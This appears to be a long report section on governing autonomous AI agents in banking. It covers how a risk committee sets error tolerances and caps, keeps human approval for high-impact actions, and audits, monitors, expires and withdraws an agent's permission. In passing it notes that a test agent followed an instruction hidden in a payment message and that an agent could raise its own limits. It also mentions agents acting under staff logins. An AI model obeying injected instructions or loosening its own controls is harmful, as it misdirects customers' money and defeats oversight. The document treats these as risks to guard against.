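A trial can show that an AI agent probably gets no more than 20 payments a month wrong, but the people who can accept losses on the bank's behalf, usually a committee, have to decide whether that is acceptable. They also have to decide which actions the agent may never take alone and how much it can lose in a single action.

### Which committee?

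"Risk committee" can refer to bodies with different jobs. A board risk committee, made up of directors, advises the board on how much risk the whole bank should take. An executive risk committee, made up of senior managers, divides that risk among the bank's businesses and monitors the totals. A model or AI governance committee, made up of specialists in areas like modelling, compliance and security, reviews individual systems.

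Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes how a large Australian bank governs AI risk. The board treats AI as a material risk and decides each year how much of that risk the bank will accept. A Model Risk Governance Committee supports the approval of models, including AI models. An AI Risk Committee oversees the AI risk framework and gives "challenge and advice" on higher-risk uses. iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* places this committee below the executives and above business-unit managers.

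A single model may not need a committee's vote. At Commonwealth Bank, someone independent of the developer reviews the model, and then an authorised individual approves it. A technical committee is involved only if the model's risk rating requires it. The bank doesn't disclose what error rate would lead it to refuse a model, and it describes how it approves AI models in general, not how it decides whether an agent can act without human approval.

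So a single task category, such as repairing missing bank codes, would normally go to an AI governance committee or to a manager whom that committee advises. The hypothetical bank could divide the decisions like this:

| Body | Usual job | Decision about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Advises the board on overall risk appetite | Which work no agent may do alone, and the total loss from all agents that the bank will accept |
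| Executive risk committee | Divides the appetite among businesses and handles exceptions | How much of that total the payments department may use |
| AI governance committee | Examines individual systems | Whether one task category meets its tolerance, and under what limits |

The FSB draft similarly separates risk appetite, the total amount and type of risk an institution will take to meet its objectives, from risk tolerance, which sets the boundaries for a specific risk. The draft suggests that a board could prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

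Somebody has to track the total loss allowed across all agents, because small allowances add up. Letting one agent lose up to $5,000 a month is trivial for a large bank, but 40 agents with the same allowance could lose $2.4 million a year. According to Deloitte's *Banking on trust*, 72% of banks have fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register, so most banks probably couldn't calculate the total.

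### An approval path on paper

The *Agent Promotion Checklist*, part of the FSI Agent Governance Framework (version 1.2, January 2026), sets out a full approval path for agents built with Microsoft's tools. It sorts agents into three zones: personal experiments, team tools and enterprise production. An agent needs approval for the third zone if, for example, it deals with customers, uses their financial data or makes decisions that affect them. The path runs as follows:

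1. The business owner completes the requirements, which include a business case, an executive sponsor, a risk assessment and tests of security, bias, performance and fallback.
2. The AI governance lead confirms that the agent is ready.
3. The governance committee reviews the documents and votes. The AI governance lead, compliance officer, head of information security and business owner must all approve, as must the general counsel if the agent faces customers.
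4. Staff release the agent in phases and set up monitoring.
5. The bank reviews the agent after 30 days and holds governance reviews every month.

If the committee refuses to sign, it records its specific concerns. The business owner's team then gets a remediation plan with a named person and a deadline before it can apply again.

This is a good record of who agreed to what, but it contains no error rate or sample size. It lists common reasons for refusal, such as incomplete tests, security concerns and missing documents, but a high error rate isn't one of them. An agent that gets 4% of payments wrong could meet every requirement, because the bank only has to complete the performance test.

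The zones also depend on whom the agent affects, not on whether a person approves its actions. The hypothetical repair agent would enter the third zone while the clerk was still approving every payment, so the bank would need a second vote before it stopped requiring the clerk's approval.

Some large banks certify agents instead. The FSB draft reports that they review an agent, approve it for use within defined boundaries and record those boundaries in an inventory. This helps when several departments reuse the same agent.

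### Deriving the tolerance from a loss budget

Suppose the hypothetical bank's executive risk committee decides that payment repair may lose $5,000 a month. Most wrong repairs cost little, because the bank gets the money back and pays only fees and staff time. The average loss is $250 per error. The error tolerance is then:

tolerance = loss budget / (cases × average loss per error)

With 2,000 cases a month, this gives 5,000 / (2,000 × 250), or 1%, which allows 20 errors a month. If the committee would accept a loss of $1,250, the tolerance would fall to 0.25%, and an agent that had passed a trial at 1% might fall far short of it. A statistician can calculate how many cases the bank needs to test either error rate, but can't say whether the bank should be willing to lose $5,000 or $1,250.

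The committee also has to decide whether $5,000 is an average or a ceiling. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make more than 20 errors in about 44% of months. It would need a true error rate of about 0.7% to stay within 20 errors in 95% of months.

Even if the bank can afford the losses, they may not be worth accepting. Promotion would save the clerk 80 to 90 hours a month, worth $3,200 to $3,600 at an assumed cost of $40 an hour. If the clerk currently catches half of the 20 errors, promotion adds ten wrong payments and $2,500 in losses, so the bank saves slightly more than it loses. If the clerk catches 80%, promotion adds 16 wrong payments and $4,000 in losses, so the bank loses money even though the agent met the 1% tolerance.

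This calculation leaves out losses to other people. If a $900 payment reaches a small supplier three weeks late, the bank may recover every dollar while the supplier struggles to pay its staff. The committee can add an amount for this harm or set a separate limit on late payments, but it shouldn't count the harm as zero.

### How one large error breaks the average

Now suppose that one error in 1,000 sends $500,000 to an account from which the bank can't recover it. The other 999 still cost $250 each on average. The true average loss per error is:

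0.999 × $250 + 0.001 × $500,000 = about $750

The $5,000 budget now covers only six errors a month, a tolerance of 0.3%. But the bank would probably not notice this in a trial, because a month with 20 errors has a 98% chance of containing no large loss. The payments department would then report an average loss of about $250. Over a year with 240 errors, the chance of at least one large loss is about 21%. A single large loss would use up more than eight years of the budget.

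Capping payment value solves this much faster than collecting more cases. Suppose a person must approve every repaired payment above $10,000. Even if one unreviewed error in 1,000 lost the full $10,000, the average loss would be only about $260, and the budget would cover 19 errors. The cap makes the average usable again by removing losses too rare to appear in a trial.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss from a mistake the agent repeats. If the agent stores the wrong account for one supplier and sends it 40 payments of $9,000 in one day, the bank could lose $360,000 without any payment exceeding the cap. Hsu and colleagues list velocity caps, which limit how much an agent can do in a given time, alongside transaction caps. The bank could limit the agent to $20,000 a day for any receiving account it has changed, which would stop the 40 payments after the second one.

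The bank shouldn't assume that an insurer or vendor will cover a large loss. According to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, insurers can now exclude generative AI from standard commercial liability policies, and vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the hypothetical bank pays its vendor $3,000 a month, it could recover at most $36,000 from the vendor, about 7% of the $500,000 loss.

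### Which actions should keep human approval?

Value caps work for payments, but many actions don't have a dollar value. For those, the committee can use the twelve action classes from Hsu and colleagues. The limits in the last column below are suggestions for the hypothetical bank. Hsu and colleagues leave such limits to the institution and its regulators.

| Action class | Example | Can the bank reverse it? | Could approval end? |
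|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search case files | Nothing to reverse | Yes, with limits on sensitive data |
| Analyse | Score a payment | Nothing to reverse | Yes |
| Draft | Write an email for a person to send | Fully | Yes |
| Recommend | Suggest which team should take a case | Fully | Yes |
| Write internally | Add a case note | Yes | Yes, after a trial |
| Commit internally | Close a case | Partly | Yes, after a trial |
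| Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty | For routine messages |
| Transact within bounds | Place a hold on an account | Partly | Yes, after a trial and with caps |
| Move funds | Release a wire | No | Only for small, routine payments |
| File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect | No |
| Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds risk | No |
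| Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | It multiplies the risk | No |

For the last three classes, even a very good record isn't enough to remove human approval. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 changes to staff permissions without an error. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be 0.1%. If one wrong change could cost the bank $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $10,000 per change. Five minutes of a person's time costs about $3, so a reviewer would be well worth paying for even if they caught only one error in five.

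An agent that changes access or delegates can alter the limits on which the committee based its decision. If it can change its own permissions, for example, it could remove its $10,000 cap. The committee couldn't infer much from its record under the old cap about how it would act without one.

Several agents working together can also complete an action that none of them is allowed to take alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it. If the committee approves each agent separately, it may never notice that it has approved an automatic payment system. It should classify the whole chain by the most serious action the agents can complete together.

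Keeping human approval for high-impact actions doesn't have to take much staff time. The FSB draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes detection rules. Its fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, but one rule can apply to millions of payments. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year.

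A bank can sometimes make an action easier to reverse instead of collecting more evidence about it. The hypothetical bank could hold each repaired payment for two hours and ask the receiving bank to confirm the account name. It could then cancel the payment during the hold, as it can with some of the trades in the "transact within bounds" class. The delay would help only if someone used those two hours to check the payment.

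### When human approval is the weaker control

Human approval can also be a bad safeguard. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues of the consultancy Deloitte argue that putting a person at every step of an agent's work may be insufficient or even counterproductive. It can cancel out the time the agent saves and lead people to approve by reflex. A committee that refuses to let an agent act without approval because "a person is checking" may be choosing the riskier option.

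Suppose the hypothetical bank's agent has a 1% error rate and the clerk, who approves payments of every size, catches only 20% of its errors. Then 16 wrong payments go out each month. The average loss on each is $750, counting the rare $500,000 mistake, so the expected loss is $12,000 a month.

The bank could instead let the agent release the 1,600 payments of up to $10,000 and have the clerk review only the 400 larger ones. The smaller payments would contain about 16 errors, which would cost about $4,200 in total. The larger payments would contain about four errors, each with an expected loss of $2,750 because all the $500,000 mistakes are in this group. If the clerk, with far fewer payments to check, catches 80% of these errors, the remaining expected loss is $2,200. The total would be about $6,400, roughly half the loss under full supervision.

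The result depends on whether the clerk pays more attention. If the catch rate stays at 20%, the expected loss rises to about $13,000, slightly more than without the change. The bank breaks even at a catch rate of about 29%. That seems achievable when the clerk's workload falls by 80%, but the bank should measure the catch rate with seeded errors before the committee relies on it.

Even $6,400 is above the $5,000 budget. A second reviewer for large payments would cut the total to about $4,600, if that person also caught 80% of errors and the two reviewers made unrelated mistakes. In practice the second reviewer may trust the first, so the committee should ask for a test of the two working together.

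Slow approval can also cause losses when the agent is trying to stop a payment. If it suspects fraud at midnight but can't hold the payment until someone approves in the morning, the money may be gone. A wrongly held payment annoys a customer, but the bank can release it later. The committee should therefore vote separately on permission to hold payments and permission to release them, because the agent may qualify for the first long before the second.

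### What the decision paper should contain

The committee can only make these choices if the payments department puts them in front of it. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document called an Agent Reliability Profile, which describes what an agent may do, the evidence for it and the changes that would make the document invalid. It's a good model for a decision paper, although the committee also needs a loss budget. The hypothetical bank's paper might look like this:

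| Item | Entry in the hypothetical paper |
|---|---|
| Scope | Missing or invalid bank codes on payments up to $10,000. Mismatched names and payments held for suspected fraud are outside the scope. |
| Configuration | The model and version, instructions, tools and access rights used in the trial |
| Tolerance | A 1% error rate, based on a loss budget of $5,000 a month |
| Test plan | 773 payments, at most three errors, one attempt. The risk function approved the plan before the trial began. |
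| Results | Two errors in 773, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.8%. No misdirected money, with an upper bound of 0.4%. |
| Reviewer catch rate | The clerk caught 41 of 50 seeded errors, or 82%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 91%. |
| Failures found | Both errors involved banks that had recently merged. In security tests, the agent once followed an instruction hidden in a payment message. |
| Limits | $10,000 per payment, $20,000 a day per changed account, and no power to change access rights |
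| Owner | The head of payment operations, by name |
| Demotion | The error counts and system changes that would return the work to the clerk |
| Expiry | The permission ends after six months unless the committee renews it. |

The error rate meets the tolerance, but the upper bound for misdirected money is 0.4%, so the trial hasn't ruled out six misdirected payments a month. At the cap, those could cost $60,000. The paper should state this plainly next to the 0.8%, and the committee should decide whether to accept it, lower the cap or ask for a longer trial.

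The paper should also describe each failure. In the example, the hidden instruction is much more worrying than the two merged banks. The department can update a list of bank codes in a day, but an agent that follows instructions in a payment message could send money wherever a fraudster chose.

Each figure should also come with its source. Hsu and colleagues label every important entry as measured, taken from the running configuration, taken from a document, attested by the owner or absent. These labels make it easier to spot contradictions, such as a policy that gives an agent read-only access when its login allows it to write. If the department copied that policy into the paper, the committee would approve a limit that the system didn't enforce.

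The expiry date follows from Han's argument that a bank can't settle an agent's authority with a one-time approval. Han also warns that approval becomes a formality if an auditor can't later work out why the agent acted. Before voting, the committee could pick three repairs from the trial and ask the department to reconstruct how the agent made them, including what it looked up and found. If the department can't do this a few weeks after the trial, it won't be able to do it for an examiner in six months.

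A risk committee should refuse to sign if certain controls are missing, however good the agent's results are. Certavixx Technologies proposes four grounds for refusal: unrestricted access to customers' money, unlimited use of tools, no tamper-proof record and an emergency stop that nobody has tested. The company sells assurance, but the principle is sound because a low error rate doesn't give the institution a way to stop a runaway agent.

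Besides full approval or rejection, the committee could approve only payments up to $2,000, let the agent repair codes but not release money, or ask for another 500 cases. If it asks for more cases, it should set the new pass mark at the same time.

### Why a signature may mean little

Many committees may not be able to judge such a paper. In late 2025, Australia's financial supervisor examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and found that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management on AI (APRA, 2026). These boards were strongly interested in AI's benefits, especially productivity, but they relied too much on vendor presentations and summaries and didn't look hard enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

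APRA also found that many of the internal audit and risk teams that should help them lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and automated decisions. Many institutions relied on checks at a single point in time, which can miss a system that gets worse later. APRA didn't say how many institutions it reviewed or how many had each weakness, but these were large firms with more resources than most.

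In Deloitte's survey research, 44% of banks monitored the risks of AI agents throughout their use, and 15% gave all staff regularly refreshed training in AI governance. Deloitte's *AI governance in banking* found that oversight was weaker for agents than for older kinds of AI. Deloitte sells advice on these problems, so it has a reason to find them, but its results are consistent with the supervisor's.

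A committee also depends on figures from the people who want its approval. Hsu and colleagues point out that risk committees and boards currently rely on the deploying institution's own description of its agents, and that even the teams deploying the agents don't always fully measure what those agents can reach. Savings are easy to count and begin at once, but losses are uncertain and may come after the sponsor has moved to another job.

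Adding more signatures doesn't necessarily help. Certavixx Technologies argues that model risk, cyber security, data and conduct teams may each see one part of an agent while nobody is accountable for the authority of the whole system. The five-person approval list in the *Agent Promotion Checklist* includes a security chief and a lawyer who can vouch for their own areas, but it gives no one the specific job of checking the error rate. If each person assumes that someone else checked it, the minutes will show unanimous approval of an error rate that nobody examined.

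Formal approval has failed to catch flaws in banks' ordinary models. In early 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office was exceeding its risk limit when it adopted a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of its portfolio. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion in what became known as the London Whale affair. The model had passed the bank's formal approval process, but the bank's own investigation found that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and may have overlooked flaws as a result. In one spreadsheet, a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated the risk.

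### Validation, vetoes and named owners

Independent validation is the most useful remedy, provided the validators collect some of the evidence themselves. Commonwealth Bank's reviewer is independent of the developer but works for the same bank. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: the institution's own description, its own tests, and tests by a qualified outside assessor. A profile's overall level is that of its weakest part, so if an outsider tested the agent's access rights but the bank tested everything else, the whole profile counts as self-tested.

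Outside testing costs more, and a bank wouldn't need it for an agent that drafts emails. For an agent that releases payments, the hypothetical bank's risk function could at least choose the sample, write the seeded errors and contact some of the receiving banks directly. The payments department would then have much less control over the result.

A validator also needs the power to stop the promotion. Commonwealth Bank's AI Risk Committee offers advice, which managers may be free to ignore. The *Agent Promotion Checklist* effectively gives every listed approver a veto, but that can block good agents as well as bad ones. If five people each independently reject 10% of good proposals, only 59% of good proposals get through. The hypothetical bank could let the risk function veto a promotion based on the evidence, and let the other reviewers veto it only for problems in their own areas. Executives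 should have to overrule the risk function in writing and report it to the board.

Making individuals accountable addresses the problem of shared responsibility. Commonwealth Bank's principles call for the bank to identify the employees accountable for an AI system and document their duties. Goss and colleagues recommend separate roles for an agent's owner, validator and steward. For example, the head of payments benefits from the hours an agent saves, so they should answer for its mistakes, but someone else should certify its error rate.

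None of this helps if the members don't understand what they are accepting. Before the vote, the chair could ask each member to write down how many wrong payments the agent may release in a month and the largest possible loss on one of them. If their answers differ, they aren't ready to vote. For the hypothetical agent, the correct answers are 16 and $10,000.

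## How is the permission audited, and what should withdraw it?

Six months after a risk committee signs off on an AI agent, an auditor may have to judge whether the approval was justified. By then the people who ran the trial may have changed jobs, and the supplier may have replaced the model. The auditor needs a record detailed enough to repeat the decision without relying on anyone's memory.

### What an auditor has to reconstruct

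The auditor of the hypothetical payment-repair agent would start with the version of the bank's rule that the risk function approved before the first payment. The rule on file allows at most three errors in 773 payments. If the payments department had raised the limit from two to three after seeing the results, an agent with three errors would appear to have passed fairly. The bank can store a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.

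The auditor next checks which cases the department counted and which it left out. The committee saw two errors in 773 payments. Suppose the agent's log shows that the trial covered 800, and that the department dropped 27 as ambiguous. If the agent got four of those wrong, the full result is six errors in 800, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.8% to about 1.5%, so the agent should have failed. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as duplicates, but somebody should write down the reason for each before finding out whether the repair was right.

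The auditor also has to establish which configuration the bank tested and compare it with the one running now. The record should show who signed off, what they had read and whether they had the authority to accept the risk.

A file that shows no errors can still contain payments wrongly marked correct, so the auditor should recheck some of them with the receiving banks. Under the zero-error formula that bank examiners use, the auditor must check 299 randomly chosen payments and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the payments marked correct are wrong.

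After promotion, the agent's log becomes the main evidence, because no clerk sees most of its actions. According to *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a November 2026 Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, US banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. They are also keeping these records where agents can't alter them, and some are studying how to detect an agent that uses a human employee's login. If the hypothetical agent released payments under the clerk's name, an auditor would count its errors as hers.

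An audit's findings can also be a reason to withdraw permission. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for high-risk AI in which the issuer could suspend or revoke a certificate if the evidence behind it turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete. The agent with six errors in 800 should go back under supervision even if nothing has gone wrong since, because the bank never had the evidence it thought it had.

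### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile from Hsu and colleagues, the model for the committee's decision paper, is also the most developed proposal for an audit record. At its centre is one bounded claim, that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. For the hypothetical agent, the claim might read:

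*Reliable at tier T3, for missing or invalid bank codes, when reading records, correcting codes and releasing payments of up to $10,000, with a daily limit on each changed account and a log the agent cannot edit.*

Each part of the claim can fail a test, so the claim is much easier to audit than a general statement that an agent is "safe". The claim about the setting fails if the agent keeps working on a case with a mismatched name instead of passing it to a person. The claim about actions fails if the agent's login lets it do something on the prohibited list, even if it has never done so. The claim about controls fails if the daily limit appears in the policy but nobody switched it on.

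The Profile's floors, or minimum results, can be strict. In one example, an agent reviews possible financial crime and drafts an account of each case for an analyst. If it makes up a single fact in a draft, it fails, however good the rest of its work is.

Each entry carries a source label, and the Profile as a whole has one of three assurance levels:

| Level | What happens | What the bank can claim |
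|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Software compiles the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what we believe we have deployed. |
| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment. | We found no critical control failure under the conditions we tested. |
| 3, Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the same tests. | Someone independent of us found the same. |

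The weakest of the claim's four parts sets the overall level:

overall level = min(autonomy, setting, actions, controls)

If an outside firm tests the hypothetical agent's actions and controls, the bank itself tests the setting, and only a policy document supports the autonomy tier, the levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1. The overall level is the lowest of these, 1. This stops a bank from advertising an expensive outside test of access rights when nobody has checked whether its reviewers read what they approve. Even an outside assessor needs the bank's own approval logs to check this, because artificial test cases can't show how attentive the staff are during ordinary work.

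The Profile is a working draft from September 2026, and no bank appears to have published a trial of it. Hsu and colleagues plan first to check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. Banks would later test their own agents, and the researchers will count this stage a success if the results surprise the banks, for example by revealing controls that exist only on paper. The researchers would drop the project's second phase if asserted Profiles cost too much or don't help anyone make decisions. The nonprofit behind the project has banks in its working group, according to MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), so a trial is at least plausible.

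The format would already help an auditor, since a bank has to write down its claims. But the levels describe who did the testing and not how much they did. An outside assessor who ran 50 payments would produce a Level 3 Profile with very weak evidence about a 1% error rate. The hypothetical committee should ask for the number of cases as well as the level.

### Permission that runs out

An expiry date is the simplest ground for withdrawal, because nobody has to notice a problem. In Srivastava's R-BED method, the maximum length of a permission depends on how closely the system needs monitoring. The strictest tier allows up to 90 days and applies when the possible harm is serious and the controls are weak, the evidence is out of date, or people may detect a failure only after the harm begins. A system that could cause severe or irreversible harm gets up to 180 days if it has verified controls,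 current evidence and fast detection.

The hypothetical committee approved its agent for six months, which roughly matches the longer period. But the bank may learn of a misdirected payment only when a supplier complains, well after the money has moved. If the bank classes such a payment as serious harm, R-BED would allow only 90 days.

Srivastava offers these periods as illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested them. Hsu and colleagues use one month in both of their worked examples, although a person still approves both agents' important actions. The time a renewal takes is a better guide than either proposal. A fresh trial of 773 payments, with the clerk repairing each one independently, takes about 77 hours. Repeating it every month would use nearly all of the 80 to 90 hours that promotion saves. Repeating it every 90 days would take about 26 hours a month, and every six months about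 13.

An expiry date also needs software to enforce it. One of R-BED's rules is that "an expired authorization is no authorization", but a date in the committee's minutes won't stop an agent from releasing payments after that date. The hypothetical bank's payment system should start requiring the clerk's approval again at midnight on the last day unless someone has entered a renewal.

### Changes that void the evidence

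The evidence can also stop applying before it expires. Hsu and colleagues would normally void a Profile if the bank gives the agent a new kind of work or a more consequential kind of action, removes a critical control, or changes the model or surrounding software in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. In their example, a supplier releases a new version of the model used by an agent that handles payment exceptions. The bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

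Srivastava thinks that voiding everything after each change is wasteful. In R-BED, each piece of evidence lists the parts of the system it depends on and how much it depends on them. The consequence then varies with the size of the change:

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
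| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a set deadline, but can't justify a wider one. The hypothetical agent's measured error rate depends critically on the model, so a major model change invalidates it. A test of whether the payment system enforces the $10,000 cap may not depend on the model, so the bank could keep using the result.

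This would save much unnecessary testing, but someone has to decide what counts as a patch, and the supplier may disagree. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model refresh moved an applicant across the lending threshold. Srivastava concedes that R-BED doesn't model the effect of many small patches, and recommends that institutions limit the total. Hsu and colleagues list the choice between full and partial retesting as an open research question.

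A bank can't assume that a newer model is safer, either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability here includes consistency across repeated runs and limits on how severe errors are. Models have improved a great deal since that February study, but the bank still needs to know whether the new version makes more mistakes on the bank's own payments.

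If an agent releases money, the bank should probably restore human approval after any model change until it has run a quick retest. It could run the new version overnight on the 773 payments from the trial, without letting any money move, and compare the repairs with the known answers. This would catch a clearly worse version, but it wouldn't replace a trial on fresh payments, especially if someone had used the old ones to tune the agent.

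An agent can change without anyone installing an update. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an authorization is still valid after an agent's memory changes or it begins a different phase of its task. Suppose the hypothetical agent saves notes about suppliers and uses them in later repairs. After six months, its model and instructions are the same as on the day of the vote, but thousands of new notes could affect its decisions. The bank could clear the notes regularly, limit what the agent can save, or include the notes in the configuration it monitors.

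### Easy to demote, hard to promote again

The third ground for withdrawal is poor performance. In the Digital Apprentice system from Weber and Taneja, software demotes an agent without human approval when people correct more than a set share of its outputs, or when its inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. To be promoted again, the agent must pass the full set of checks and a person must authorize it again. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal for turning an agent's repeated tasks into fixed routines, also requires authorization for every promotion but not for reducing autonomy.

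The costs justify this. If the hypothetical bank demotes a good agent by mistake, it loses clerk-hour savings of $3,200 to $3,600 a month. If it fails to demote an agent with a 3% error rate, the agent makes 60 errors a month, at an average loss of $250 each. Those errors cost $15,000 a month, three times the loss budget.

A committee would also be slow to demote an agent it had recently approved. Members may want another month of data, and the department that benefits from the agent will have an explanation for the errors. An automatic rule returns the work to the clerk first, so any argument about the errors happens afterwards.

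Weber and Taneja's trigger, however, depends on people correcting the agent's outputs, and after promotion people step in only for exceptions. Errors in payments that nobody reviews go uncorrected, so the correction rate can stay at zero while the error rate rises. The bank therefore has to check some payments that are not exceptions.

### How quickly would the bank notice?

Suppose the agent now handles all 2,000 payments a month without approval, with a true error rate of 0.5%. Someone checks a random 5%, or 100 payments, and the bank demotes the agent if three or more are wrong. The agent's error rate then rises to 3%, perhaps because a supplier updated the model.

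The trigger fires in about 58% of months after the change, and has a 1.4% chance of firing by mistake in any month before it. But after the change the agent makes about 60 errors a month, and the checker sees only three of them on average. The bank would take an average of 1.7 months to demote the agent, which would have made about 100 wrong repairs by then. The trigger also has an 18% chance of not firing in the first two months.

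Checking more payments makes the change much easier to detect. With a 20% sample, or 400 payments, the bank can set the trigger at six errors and keep the false-alarm rate at about 1.6% a month. The trigger then fires in 98% of months after the change. At three minutes per payment, monthly checking time rises from five hours to 20.

A cumulative-sum chart gets more out of the same sample by carrying evidence over from one month to the next. It works like this:

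1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 70 points for each error in the sample.
3. Subtract one point for each correct repair, but never let the score fall below zero.
4. Demote the agent when the score reaches a set limit.

The weights come from comparing likelihoods, as in Wald's sequential test. An error is six times as likely at a 3% error rate as at 0.5%, while a correct repair is slightly less likely, so one error raises the score by about as much as 70 correct repairs lower it. Unlike in Wald's test, the score can't fall below zero, so a good year can't hide a bad month that follows it.

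| Monitoring method | Checking time per month | Average time between false alarms | Average number of wrong repairs before demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sample, three errors in a month | 5 hours | 6 years | 100 |
| 5% sample, chart with a limit of 165 | 5 hours | 6 years | 80 |
| 20% sample, six errors in a month | 20 hours | 5 years | 60 |
| 20% sample, chart with a limit of 210 | 20 hours | 5 years | 27 |

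Using the chart with the larger sample, the bank would demote the agent after about two weeks. The chart does better partly because the bank updates it after every checked payment instead of at the end of the month. With the chart, raising the sample from 5% to 20% prevents about 55 wrong repairs each time the agent deteriorates this badly. Those repairs would cost about $14,000, while the extra checking costs $7,200 a year. The larger sample is therefore worth paying for if such a decline happens at least once every two years, which seems likely because suppliers replace their models so often.

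A larger sample can also supply the evidence for renewal. Over six months, the bank would check 2,400 payments, and 15 or fewer errors would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1%. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would meet that standard about 84% of the time. Over three months, the bank would check 1,200 payments and could allow at most six errors. The same agent would pass only about 60% of the time. A short expiry period therefore makes a good agent more likely to fail the test, because the bank has fewer payments to check.

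*Making Agents More Consistent* suggests paying for this kind of sampling with a percentage of the savings. That's a sensible way to protect it, because checks that rarely find anything are easy to cut when a manager needs to save money.

All these figures assume that the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker misses half of them, the monthly chance that the simple trigger fires falls from 58% to 19%. The bank should keep seeding errors after promotion, this time to test the checker.

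### Complaints and other outcomes

Customers can tell the bank about errors that its sample missed. If they report one wrong repair in five, complaints reveal about as many errors as a 20% sample would, without the bank having to check a sample. The hypothetical bank would receive about two complaints a month before the change and 12 afterwards, so a trigger of six complaints would work about as well as it does for the sample.

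But complaints arrive late. If they take three weeks, the agent makes about 40 more wrong repairs before the bank hears of the first. Complaints are also a biased sample of the agent's errors. A supplier who doesn't get paid will call, while a customer with a misspelled reference may never notice. Someone who receives money by mistake has a reason to stay quiet.

The bank should therefore use random checks to estimate the overall error rate, and also track complaints, returned payments and recall requests, which are more likely to reveal the errors that cost people money. If complaints triple while the random checks find few errors, the checker may be making the same mistake as the agent.

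The committee's decision paper had an entry for demotion, which the hypothetical bank could now fill in:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The permission reaches its expiry date | The payment system requires approval for every repair |
| The model, instructions, tools or access rights change | The same, until the new configuration passes a retest |
| The chart for the 20% sample reaches 210 | The same, until the agent passes a new trial and the committee signs again |
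| Six wrong repairs come to light through complaints or returned payments in a month | The same |
| One payment goes to the wrong account | The payment system stops releases of that type, and the head of payment operations investigates the same day |
| An audit finds that the trial left out errors | The payment system requires approval while the risk function recounts |

The single-payment rule is deliberately stricter than the error tolerance. Srivastava has a similar default, under which a completed harm of a serious kind stops the system until someone has reviewed it. Most of these reviews will be short, and the agent's other work can continue in the meantime.

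After a demotion, the bank has to work out what happened before it starts a new trial. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of apparent decline. The agent may have become worse, the experts may have changed how they do the work, or the standard for judging it may have changed. If a new checker marks abbreviated company names as errors and the old one accepted them, the recorded error rate will jump although the agent hasn't changed. The bank should still demote the agent before investigating, because a few weeks of unnecessary supervision does little harm.

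### Knight Capital

Detecting a problem doesn't help if nobody acts on it. A clear example from finance predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, automated trading software at the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, describes what went wrong.

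Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched that function on. Knight had also moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped once an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, the system made four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

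Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. A dashboard that the hypothetical agent's monitoring software sends every morning could easily be ignored too. Srivastava requires a named owner for every signal, and doesn't count a signal as monitoring if nobody has time to review it.

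Senior staff at Knight noticed the problem when the market opened, as a huge position built up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so a person had to know the figure to see that the firm had exceeded it.

Knight's response then made things worse. The firm had no procedures for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so orders continued while its technologists looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Going back to a previous version is only safe if someone has tested it, and the hypothetical bank shouldn't assume that an older model will work with its current tools.

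Knight's records were also inadequate. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was so incomplete that reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who signed similar statements noticed the difference.

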